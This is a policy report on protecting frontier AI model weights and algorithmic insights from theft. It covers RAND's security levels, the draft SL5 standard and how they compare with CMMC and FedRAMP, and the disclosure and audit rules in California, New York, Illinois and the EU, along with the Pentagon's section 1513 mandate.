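Any assessor needs a list of security requirements to check. CMMC's list is meant to protect military information, and FedRAMP's is meant to protect federal agencies' data. For model weights, the usual starting point is RAND's 2024 framework, which grades a developer's defenses from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5).

### Five kinds of attacker

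RAND sorted hacking operations into five classes by their resources and skill, then defined a security level for each class as the protection a system needs to stop it. Each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it and adds more.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
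| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption whenever they move, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider threat program, expert attack testers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
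| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the processor, so someone who controls the rest of the machine still can't read it.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to decide which safeguards belonged at which level. It listed 38 ways attackers could reach a model's weights, grouped into nine categories. Four categories cover conventional hacking: running unauthorized code, misusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for example through a forgotten copy of the weights. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and other ways into isolated networks,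 physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and recruiting or coercing staff.

The experts scored each route's feasibility for each class of attacker from 1 to 5. The framework introduces defenses against a route at the lowest security level where the route scored above 1 for that level's attackers. Eight of the routes were probably infeasible for amateurs and criminals but feasible for states.

A developer can't make up for a weakness in one category with strength in another. Excellent encryption, for example, doesn't stop a bribed engineer who has permission to use the weights. RAND also calls for independent layers of defense, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of breaking each layer, two layers would stop 75 percent of attempts, four about 94 percent, and eight more than 99 percent. But if one administrator can switch off all eight, the attacker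 needs only to compromise that administrator. An assessor can easily count the layers but will find it much harder to establish that they are independent.

The framework refers to both of the government's certification programs, CMMC and FedRAMP. SL3 includes the safeguards in NIST SP 800-171, which CMMC Level 2 also requires, and eventually those of CMMC Level 3. SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that given to top secret intelligence. However, the certification requirements are single entries among the about 40 measures that SL3 adds and the 40 or so more that SL4 adds. CMMC overlaps with some of the other entries, such as penetration testing, but it has no equivalent to SL3's requirement for software that keeps authorized staff from copying the weights.

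The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 safeguards would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. A certificate for SL2 would therefore rest on a fairly settled view of what works, unlike one for SL5.

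### A standard for the highest level

RAND described its levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", but SL5 now has a draft standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded a year earlier that consults about 100 technical specialists, including security engineers from leading AI developers. They thank contributors including senior security officials at OpenAI and Anthropic, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

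The draft SL5 standard describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. The standard's main use case is a developer close to automating AI research. Such a developer would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept cutting the model off from the internet.

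The SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue from which FedRAMP draws its security controls. It reprints NIST's controls and adds instructions specific to AI. For example, one NIST control requires an organization to prevent anyone from secretly copying data out and to test whether its defenses work. The overlay also requires hardware to limit how fast data can leave. An assessor who knows FedRAMP would recognize the format and could see at once which requirements are new.

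Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard draws on ten families of controls: access control, configuration management, identification and authentication, physical protection, program management, personnel security, acquisition, supply chain risk, communications protection, and system integrity. It covers only requirements that take years to prepare. Later versions are meant to build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle secret information. The *SL5 Control Catalog* already starts from Impact Level 6, which includes FedRAMP High, then changes some control selections and adds new controls.

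The building requirements come from the rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. Wireless devices are forbidden, as are windows unless safety codes require them. Entrances must have two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an employee. Computers that process the weights must sit in shielded racks that weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, because spies can reconstruct information from those signals.

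The AI chips must run only approved, digitally signed code, keep the host computer from reading their memory, and encrypt the data they send each other. Current chips fall short of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of this protection and that commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attack. Designing such features into a chip takes years, so developers have to ask manufacturers for them well in advance.

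The standard sets five sensitivity levels for staff. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the government's form for security clearances, and people at the top two levels also go through interviews. The developer rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure area unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times.

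### A cap on outgoing data

The weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated networks inside the larger isolated network. A hardware cap limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so even a thief who defeats every other safeguard would need time to copy the weights out. The standard doesn't set a number for the cap.

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the developer wants a theft to take at least a year. The cap on outgoing data would be about 5.5 gigabytes a day. That is roughly 900 million words of plain text, far more than a research team could read. But if the same enclave served 100 million people a day, it could send each person only about nine words. A cap this strict suits a model kept for internal research much better than a popular chatbot.

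Running the model in more enclaves would help serve the public, but it would also speed up theft. Someone who controlled ten enclaves holding the same model could take a different tenth of it from each and finish in about five weeks. An assessor would therefore have to consider the enclaves together, as well as the cap on each.

The cap also makes it harder to train a model in several places at once, because each enclave must be in a single building and transfers above the cap must travel on encrypted drives that people carry. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across distant sites infeasible and ask for better ideas. RAND's experts had a heated debate about the same safeguard. Some called it incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

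### Ideas are harder to confine than weights

A cap on outgoing data protects model weights because they are enormous, but it would not protect algorithmic insights, which are techniques or know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these insights. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who stole several years of such improvements could save a great deal of time and money.

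Insights exist in code, documents, messages and researchers' memories, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 routes to them, compared with 38 for model weights. Experts rated leaks through people and poor procedures as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

The main defense is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information they need. The report defines five insight security levels alongside the five for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal classification of data and an insider threat program. At the fourth and fifth, a developer might have to restrict researchers' travel and whom they talk to.

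A developer could reasonably choose SL4 for its model weights and only SL2 for its algorithmic insights. A certificate should therefore specify which of these it covers, because a developer that guards its weights perfectly could still have the method for making its next model stolen. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

### What CMMC and FedRAMP already require

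The table compares six safeguards for weights with the requirements of CMMC and FedRAMP. The CMMC entries follow NIST SP 800-171 and the 24 additional requirements in the CMMC regulation. The FedRAMP entries follow the traditional High baseline. "Partly" means the program requires a weaker or more general version of the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Source | CMMC Level 2 | CMMC Level 3 | FedRAMP High |
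|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cap on outgoing data | RAND, SL4; Thiergart and colleagues | No, only control over where CUI may flow | No, but stricter control of transfers between networks | No, but monitoring for secret copying |
| Confidential computing | RAND, SL4; Thiergart and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Vetting staff for espionage risk | Thiergart and colleagues | Partly: screening before access | Partly: adds a response to adverse information about an employee | Partly: screening and rescreening |
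| Two people to approve sensitive actions | RAND, SL3; Thiergart and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Only approved software may run | RAND, SL4; Thiergart and colleagues | Partly: the firm may instead block a list of forbidden software | Partly: adds integrity checks on critical software | Yes |
| Simulated attacks | RAND, SL3 | No | Yes, yearly penetration tests | Yes, penetration tests and realistic exercises |

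FedRAMP High comes closest, but none of the programs requires confidential computing, two-person approval or a cap on outgoing data. These controls would make it harder to steal weights, even for someone who already had access. CMMC and FedRAMP do more to keep outsiders from getting that access.

Two-person approval would be easy to add. It appears in NIST SP 800-172, the source of CMMC Level 3's extra requirements, but the Pentagon left it out of the 24 it selected. A law that applied CMMC Level 3 to AI developers without changes would not require it.

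The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats SP 800-172 and the high-impact baseline of SP 800-53 as suitable general standards for protecting unreleased weights. It also points to NIST's lists that match controls across standards. A developer with a FedRAMP certification could use these lists to avoid proving the same thing twice, as long as the earlier assessment covered the systems that hold the weights.

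### The level developers have reached

Public estimates put the leading developers around SL3. They rely on private information and personal judgment, and a reader should treat them as rough.

In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and talks to these companies, but noted that none of this was public and presented the estimate as a personal one.

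An outside commentator gave a less generous assessment in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a forum post based on what companies had published. The commentator guessed that one developer was slightly above SL2, and found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible and a stronger claim by xAI very implausible.

The most recent estimate comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported on December 4, 2026, that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Another account puts them below SL3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The difference matters because a developer below SL3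 may be unable to stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee, let alone a state.

This is better evidence than the earlier estimates because it draws on reviews of the companies. But the people who supplied the levels are anonymous, and RAND's levels leave reviewers considerable discretion. Two reviewers could place the same company at different levels if one insisted on every safeguard and the other accepted substitutes. This discretion also makes progress hard to measure. The estimates from May 2025 and December 2026 are about the same, which could mean that developers hardly improved or that the later reviewers were stricter.

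RAND said in 2024 that SL5, the top level of its scale, was not yet possible. A year later, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's framework, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of the best AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. According to MATS, a research training program, the team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centers with leading developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that without a special effort, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5.

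### Tight security and fast research

Developers could move faster toward SL5, but the safeguards would slow their research. Researchers often write a few lines of code, run them on a model, look at the result and try again. The SL5 standard forbids this interactive coding inside a weight enclave, where all code must be tested and digitally signed before it runs. If approval took a day, a researcher who used to try 20 variations a day could try only one.

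The standard softens the effect by letting researchers run untested code in confined environments outside the enclaves. That works for experiments that need only the model's answers, but not for people who study a model's internal workings, because they need direct access to the weights. Some of them are studying whether the model is safe, so strict weight security could slow safety research as well.

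Staffing is another difficulty. Thiergart argued that government clearances take too long for the AI industry, that the government's usual compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much to be practical, and that many essential researchers are not US citizens. Moving everyone to a remote, secure site would also be hard, since few engineers want to live in such a place.

Competition discourages any one developer from accepting these delays alone. Nevo also estimates that a full-scale SL5 data center would cost tens of billions of dollars, and thinks one is unlikely to be built without government support. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the federal government should treat the developers' security as its own responsibility and not leave it to business decisions.

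The SL5 Task Force proposes a compromise in which developers would build the secure facilities and order the right chips now, but keep working normally until they decided to switch to SL5. The switch should then take no more than six months. This avoids years of unnecessary delay if the most dangerous models arrive late, but it requires someone to recognize the right moment at least six months ahead, while competitors are pressing them to wait. It also does nothing about intruders who already have access. RAND notes that most intrusions by skilled, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, so a developer might move its weights into a secure facility after they had already been copied.

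### What an assessor could check

An assessor could check some of these requirements using documents alone. They could read the vetting files to see whether the developer rescreened people on time, compare the list of sensitive jobs with the list of people who can reach the weights, and check the inventory of suppliers. These records can establish that the developer followed its procedure, but not that an employee is loyal. According to the standard, private vetting may not be good enough for SL5 without the government's help.

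Other requirements call for a test, and many of the tests are simple. An assessor could try to send a large file out of an enclave and time the transfer, ask one employee to approve an action that should require two people, or try to load unsigned code onto a chip. Engineers can measure how much of a radio signal escapes from a shielded rack. The standard tells developers to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, and an outside assessor could repeat those tests.

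For several requirements, nobody has a settled test:

- **Filtering hostile data.** The standard requires developers to screen outside data for material that could corrupt a model or trick it into misbehaving, but acknowledges that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers.
- **Combined operations.** A chip may run only approved operations, yet an attacker might arrange several harmless ones in a sequence that leaks the weights. Researchers have proposed ways to prevent this, but it is unclear whether they are practical for ordinary AI work.
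- **Long-distance links.** The standard requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link between sites, so that one flaw can't defeat both. Its drafters are not sure that even this would keep out a leading state.
- **The building as a whole.** The developer's own security chief or site manager approves the secure area, where the government would normally approve a comparable intelligence facility. The standard itself asks whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance, a question that bears directly on who should certify developers.

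The hardest thing to test is whether the defenses work together against the attacker that SL5 describes. A team of 20 testers working for three months puts in five person-years. A state that assigned 1,000 people for two years would put in 2,000 person-years, or 400 times as much. A break-in by the testers shows that the developer has failed, but a state might still succeed where the testers couldn't.

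Nevo proposes that the government test developers by attacking them itself. The National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would run exercises every quarter, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and borrowed employee credentials. No commercial tester could match this, but the agencies would have to risk exposing valuable hacking tools to test a private company. The SL5 Task Force is still developing its own methods for simulated attacks, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*. Until such methods exist, an assessor could certify that a developer has installed particular SL5 safeguards, but not that it could withstand an SL5 attack.

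## What AI developers disclose about their own security

Outsiders can't test whether someone could steal model weights from a developer's data center, so most of them have to rely on what the developer publishes. The major developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. When California enacted SB 53 in 2025, its legislature found that publishing these frameworks had become an industry custom, but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently (text of the law from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies). California, New York and the European Union now have rules on what developers must disclose, and each set includes a duty related to the security of model weights.

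| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Companies that sign the Code and have a model with "systemic risk" |
| What the public sees | A framework, with redactions | A more detailed framework, with redactions | A summary where needed to assess or reduce risk, with removals |
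| What the regulator sees about weight security | The published framework | The published framework, unless the regulator's own rules require more | A report without redactions, unless national security law requires them |
| Outside security review | Not required | Not required | Only if the company's own expertise is inadequate |
| Reporting a theft of weights | Within 15 days, if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Within five days |
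| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Fines under the EU's AI Act, and measures such as recalling a model |
| Status | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

### California's single item

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

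SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for the security practices a developer describes in its framework. A developer could promise very little and still comply, as long as it did what it promised. But failing to follow a published framework is itself a violation, so SB 53 is stronger than a simple disclosure law, at least for developers that promise something definite.

The law also doesn't define "unreleased". The term presumably covers a model that the public can use through a website but can't download, since the developer hasn't released the weights. The European Code is clearer, because its duty lasts until the developer makes the weights publicly available or securely deletes them.

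A developer may redact its framework to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require the developer to send that version to the state. California's attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

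SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorized access to weights, or their theft, only if it "results in death or bodily injury" or if the harm amounts to a catastrophe. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model in March and used it quietly for a year, the developer could discover the theft in April and have no duty under the law to tell the state, and its public framework might look just as reassuring as before.

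SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents who reasonably believes that the developer has violated the law and tells the attorney general. A security engineer who knew the framework was false would probably qualify. But SB 53 offers whistleblowers no share of the penalty, whereas MORSECORP's head of security received $851,000 under the False Claims Act. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small, at about 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer that earns just over $500 million a year.

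An earlier version of California's bill also required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give what a California State Assembly analysis called the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of the audits among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Another change raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

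### New York's retreat and its new regulator

New York's original bill, introduced in 2025 and published by the State Senate, was more demanding. It counted the theft of model weights as a safety incident if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. It also required a safety protocol that would let the developer or a third party "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. This requirement is a good test of a disclosure, because a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards would fail it.

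Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced most of the original with California's wording. It drops the "readily ascertain" test and requires developers to report a theft of weights only under the conditions in California's law. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell to $1 million from the $10 million described in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

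The amended act is still stricter than SB 53 in a few ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, including the security of its weights. It may not develop or operate a covered model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but the office can require other information.

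This office may matter more than the act's wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has broad power to make rules under the act and has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. Developers will share the office's costs, so it won't depend on fees from companies that could choose a more lenient assessor. But the act doesn't expressly require the office to inspect anyone's security, and a court might not let it create an audit requirement that lawmakers left out.

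### What Europe's Code requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause serious harm across the European market. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance with the Act by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls.

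A company that signs must set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers that its safeguards should stop. These must include insiders and an outside group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company. By comparison, the draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

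The Code does not expressly require protection against foreign governments. It requires a developer to consider "other expected threat actors", based partly on how capable its models are, but the developer decides which actors to expect. A developer that doubted it could stop attacks by a leading state might be tempted to leave that state out of its security goal.

Unlike the American laws, the Code lists safeguards for the weights. They include:

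- an internal registry of every device and location that stores the weights
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device that the company does not manage
- encryption during storage and transport, with the keys in a secure chip
- confidential computing, where appropriate
- limits on how quickly data can leave through software that has access to the weights
- a review at least every six months of which people and programs have access
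- background checks on staff who can reach the weights

This list fits AI developers better than CMMC's 110 requirements, which include neither confidential computing nor a hardware cap on outgoing data. A company may use a different safeguard if it achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitution to the European AI Office, which oversees these rules. FedRAMP similarly lets officials accept alternative safeguards.

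The Code exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing the less capable model. But "less capable" could be hard to judge if a closed model is worse than the downloadable one at most tasks but better at designing cyberattacks.

A company must normally give the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time a model goes on the market, although it can get up to 15 extra business days if it sends an interim report. The report describes the Security Goal, every security safeguard in use and how the safeguards meet the goal. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report at least every six months. The public gets only a summary. This answers the usual objection that disclosure would help attackers, because the regulator can read details that would be unsafe to publish.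 It also creates another valuable target for spies, since the AI Office will hold descriptions of several developers' defenses.

The Code's weakest provision calls for "regular independent external security reviews" only where the company judges its own expertise inadequate. The rule on testing models for dangerous abilities is much stricter. Companies must use independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A company could therefore be required to have outsiders test its model for dangerous abilities without needing any outside review of its protections against theft.

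When a company commissions an outside security review under the Code, it must give the AI Office any available report, subject to confidentiality agreements. The reviewer must not depend financially on the company. Read strictly, this could exclude an assessor that earns much of its income from one developer, which would avoid some of the problems with the Gujarat auditors.

### Illinois adds an auditor

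In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. Developers must hire a third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. It also reports that Illinois modeled the law largely on those of California and New York.

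An auditor could discover that a developer had promised to encrypt its weights and hadn't done so, which is an improvement on asking readers to trust the framework. But if the developer writes the framework, as it does in California, the audit would show whether the developer kept its own promises, not whether its weights were safe. A developer with modest promises could pass easily, while one with better security might fail because it had promised more.

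### Laws that Congress could override

All three state laws could give way to a federal one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not itself repeal any state law.

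Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The bill would block state AI laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would cover laws on AI development, which would probably include all three state laws. If so, California would lose its power to penalize a developer for a false framework. The European Union's AI Office would still receive unredacted reports from American developers that had signed the Code.

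### Which statements an outsider can check

Developers can meet a legal duty to publish without telling readers much. Their statements about weight security vary in how specific they are and in whether anyone outside the company can check them. The examples below are hypothetical, though several follow the safeguards in the European Code.

| Statement | Kind | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
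| "We pay researchers who report flaws in our public systems" | Specific and checkable | Report a flaw and see whether the company responds |
| "This firm tested our weight storage in May, and here is its report" | Specific and partly checkable | Ask the firm to confirm it, and read what the test covered |
| "We encrypt all stored weights with 256-bit keys" | Specific but not checkable | Nothing, without access to the servers |
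| "We know the location of every copy of our weights" | Specific but not checkable | Nothing, unless a missing copy turns up |
| "We meet Security Level 3" | Specific in form, but not checkable | Ask which safeguards the company counted |
| "We use industry-leading security" | General | Nothing, because no finding could contradict it |

Outsiders can usually check a developer's statements about its public systems most easily. They can't see where the model weights are stored, who can access them or how fast data can leave, which are the details that matter most for theft. A third party's report could help if it names the reviewer, describes the scope of the assessment and includes the failures, but a statement that "external experts" had reviewed the company's security would add little.

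Some developers' promises, such as to protect weights from organized criminals and disloyal employees, fall between these categories. The European definition, which specifies ten professionals and €1 million, would make such a promise precise, but readers still couldn't tell whether the developer had kept it.

The same problem arises with claims about Security Levels. The forum commentator who judged the claims of Google DeepMind and xAI had access only to published material. The commentator may be right about both companies, but a reader who disagreed would have no test to settle the question, and neither would a company that wanted to prove the commentator wrong without revealing its defenses.

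Security reviews have produced better evidence, but it does not necessarily reach the public, which learned of the critical reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic from a newspaper. California's SB 53 does not require a developer to publish a critical review or send it to the state. However, a developer that kept claiming strong protection after reading the review would find it harder to argue that its statement was "reasonable under the circumstances", one condition of the law's exception for honest mistakes. Under the European Code, by contrast, the AI Office should receive the review itself if the developer commissioned it to meet the Code and confidentiality agreements allow.

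### When a developer lowers its own standard

A developer that finds a security promise too difficult to keep can break it, delay the model or change the promise. SB 53 penalizes breaking the promise but permits changing it. The developer must publish any material change to its framework, and a justification for it, within 30 days.

Suppose a developer has promised in its published framework that no single employee can copy its weights. A week before launching a new model, it discovers that about 50 engineers still can. It could spend months rebuilding its systems, or it could rewrite the promise to cover only outside attackers, launch on schedule and publish the revised framework up to 30 days later. Readers might then learn of the weaker promise only after the model was in use. The attorney general might argue that the developer had to follow the old framework until it published the new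 one, but the law does not clearly settle this.

A developer can have good reasons for such a change. It might drop a safeguard because a better one has replaced it, or narrow a promise because the original was impossible to keep. The published justification should help readers distinguish these cases from changes made under commercial pressure, but the developer writes it and chooses what evidence to include.

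The European Code makes it harder for a developer to weaken its security commitments unnoticed. The developer would have to update its report to the AI Office if the change seriously undermined its earlier argument that the model's risks were acceptable. It would also have to finish assessing the risks before releasing a deliberate change to a model. An official could then compare the old and new Security Goals and ask why the new one no longer listed insiders.

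### The case for disclosure

Disclosure can begin almost at once, because a developer that already has a security team can describe its practices without waiting for an accredited assessor or for the government to train hundreds of people. By contrast, the audits that California abandoned would have started more than four years after the law passed, and those in Illinois will start a year after the rest of its law takes effect. Disclosure also costs much less than a FedRAMP authorization, on which cloud companies told GAO they had spent about $1.5 million on average, though leading developers could easily afford that.

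Disclosure rules can also keep up with new security methods. CMMC still uses the 2020 revision of its standard, and a contractor with a better safeguard may have to persuade an assessor that it counts. Under SB 53, a developer can adopt the safeguard and update its framework. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues that requiring transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The argument is especially persuasive for SL4 and SL5, where experts disagree about what works and a fixed list might require the wrong safeguards.

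A developer can also leave out of a public framework any details that would help an attacker, but an outside assessor has to see the defenses in detail and is therefore another possible source of leaks. For a developer whose main adversary is a foreign intelligence service, each additional person who knows how it stores its weights is a real risk.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers need evidence to write good rules. Acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may expose society to serious harm. Requiring developers to explain their practices produces evidence in the meantime. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Some contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI.

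### The case against relying on it

For weight security, SB 53 relies much more on developers' own accounts than on verification. The state receives a framework that the developer wrote and may have redacted, and most thefts of weights would not trigger a report. Singer and colleagues accept that California will need to strengthen its system for assessing developers and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Without those changes, the law may produce many descriptions of developers' safeguards with very little evidence of whether the safeguards work.

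The experience of defense contractors gives reason to doubt AI developers' accounts of their own security. Contractors had a fixed list of requirements, a numerical score and the threat of triple damages, yet some reported scores more than 240 points too high. AI developers choose their own requirements, report no common score and face a much smaller penalty. Their stronger interest in protecting their own property doesn't make their descriptions of their security more accurate.

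Letting developers choose the standard they are held to also rewards vague promises. Suppose one developer publishes 40 specific safeguards, each with a 5 percent chance of lapsing during the year. If the lapses are independent, the developer has an 87 percent chance of breaking at least one promise. On average it will break two, which could bring penalties of up to $2 million in California if the attorney general discovers both and each counts as a violation. A second developer with the same safeguards promises only "appropriate measures". It tells the public far less but also takes on far less legal risk, because it is unlikely to break any promise that a court could identify. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" should reduce the advantage of being vague, if the state's regulator is willing to reject vague frameworks.

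Developers are also hard to compare because they describe their security in different terms. If one promises to stop "well-resourced criminals" and another "sophisticated non-state actors", a customer can't tell which has promised more. A common scale like RAND's would help, but only if developers counted the same safeguards when rating themselves and someone checked the ratings.

ARI wants a federal law that lets agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. It praised the RAISE Act for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections, but New York's 2026 amendments replaced that requirement with a duty to describe their protections. Under formal standards, developers would no longer benefit from vague descriptions, since all of them would have to meet the same minimum. The standards could also become outdated, as CMMC's have, so an agency would need the power to revise them quickly.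 SB 53 requires a yearly review of whether the law is keeping up with the technology, but the review covers only the definitions of which models and developers fall under the law, not how well those developers must protect their weights.

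## Section 1513, the law that extends CMMC to AI systems

State laws like SB 53 make developers describe how they protect their weights. The Pentagon can go further by making the protection itself a condition of its contracts. Congress ordered it to do so in section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy bill, which became law on December 18, 2025.

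### What the Pentagon has to write

The US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the secretary of defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for the AI systems the department acquires. The framework covers each system and all the components involved in developing and deploying it, including its source code, model weights, training data, details of its development methods, and the software that tests whether it is trustworthy.

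Unlike CMMC, the framework covers the weights of models the Pentagon has acquired, even if the developer trained them for its own business and still owns them. It also covers algorithmic insights.

The framework must deal with four main kinds of risk:

- insider threats and other risks involving the Defense Department's own workforce
- weaknesses in the supply chain, such as counterfeit parts or poisoned training data
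- tampering by adversaries
- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems or data

The first item refers to the department's workforce, not the developer's, so the framework could cover a disloyal engineer at the developer only under the heading of theft. The framework must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

The law requires security proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk that theft or tampering would create. The Pentagon must prioritize the most capable systems, which are likely to attract the most skilled attackers. The strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the government's term for systems that handle classified information, intelligence, weapons and military command. This implies tiered requirements, but the law doesn't set the number of tiers or define how capable a model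 must be to fall under the top one. An ambitious top tier could come close to RAND's SL5.

The framework must, "to the maximum extent feasible", draw on NIST's SP 800 publications and be "an extension or augmentation" of existing Pentagon programs, including CMMC. CMMC would need many additions, since it lacks several of the draft SL5 standard's safeguards against weight theft. The Pentagon could borrow those safeguards, but under the law, extra requirements should preferably suit all the department's software. The law does allow some requirements specific to highly capable AI, and a cap on outgoing data would have to be one of them.

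### The contract rule and the cost of delay

The Pentagon must also change its contract regulations, "or take other similar action", to make contractors follow the framework, which will not bind any company by itself. The requirements must be narrowly tailored to the technology each contractor handles and what the contractor does with it. A cloud company that only hosts a model, for example, should not have to vet the researchers who trained it.

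The Pentagon must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks. This is sensible, since the strictest safeguards would slow research. But the comparison will tend to favor speed, because delays are easier to see than the thefts a safeguard prevented, which nobody can count.

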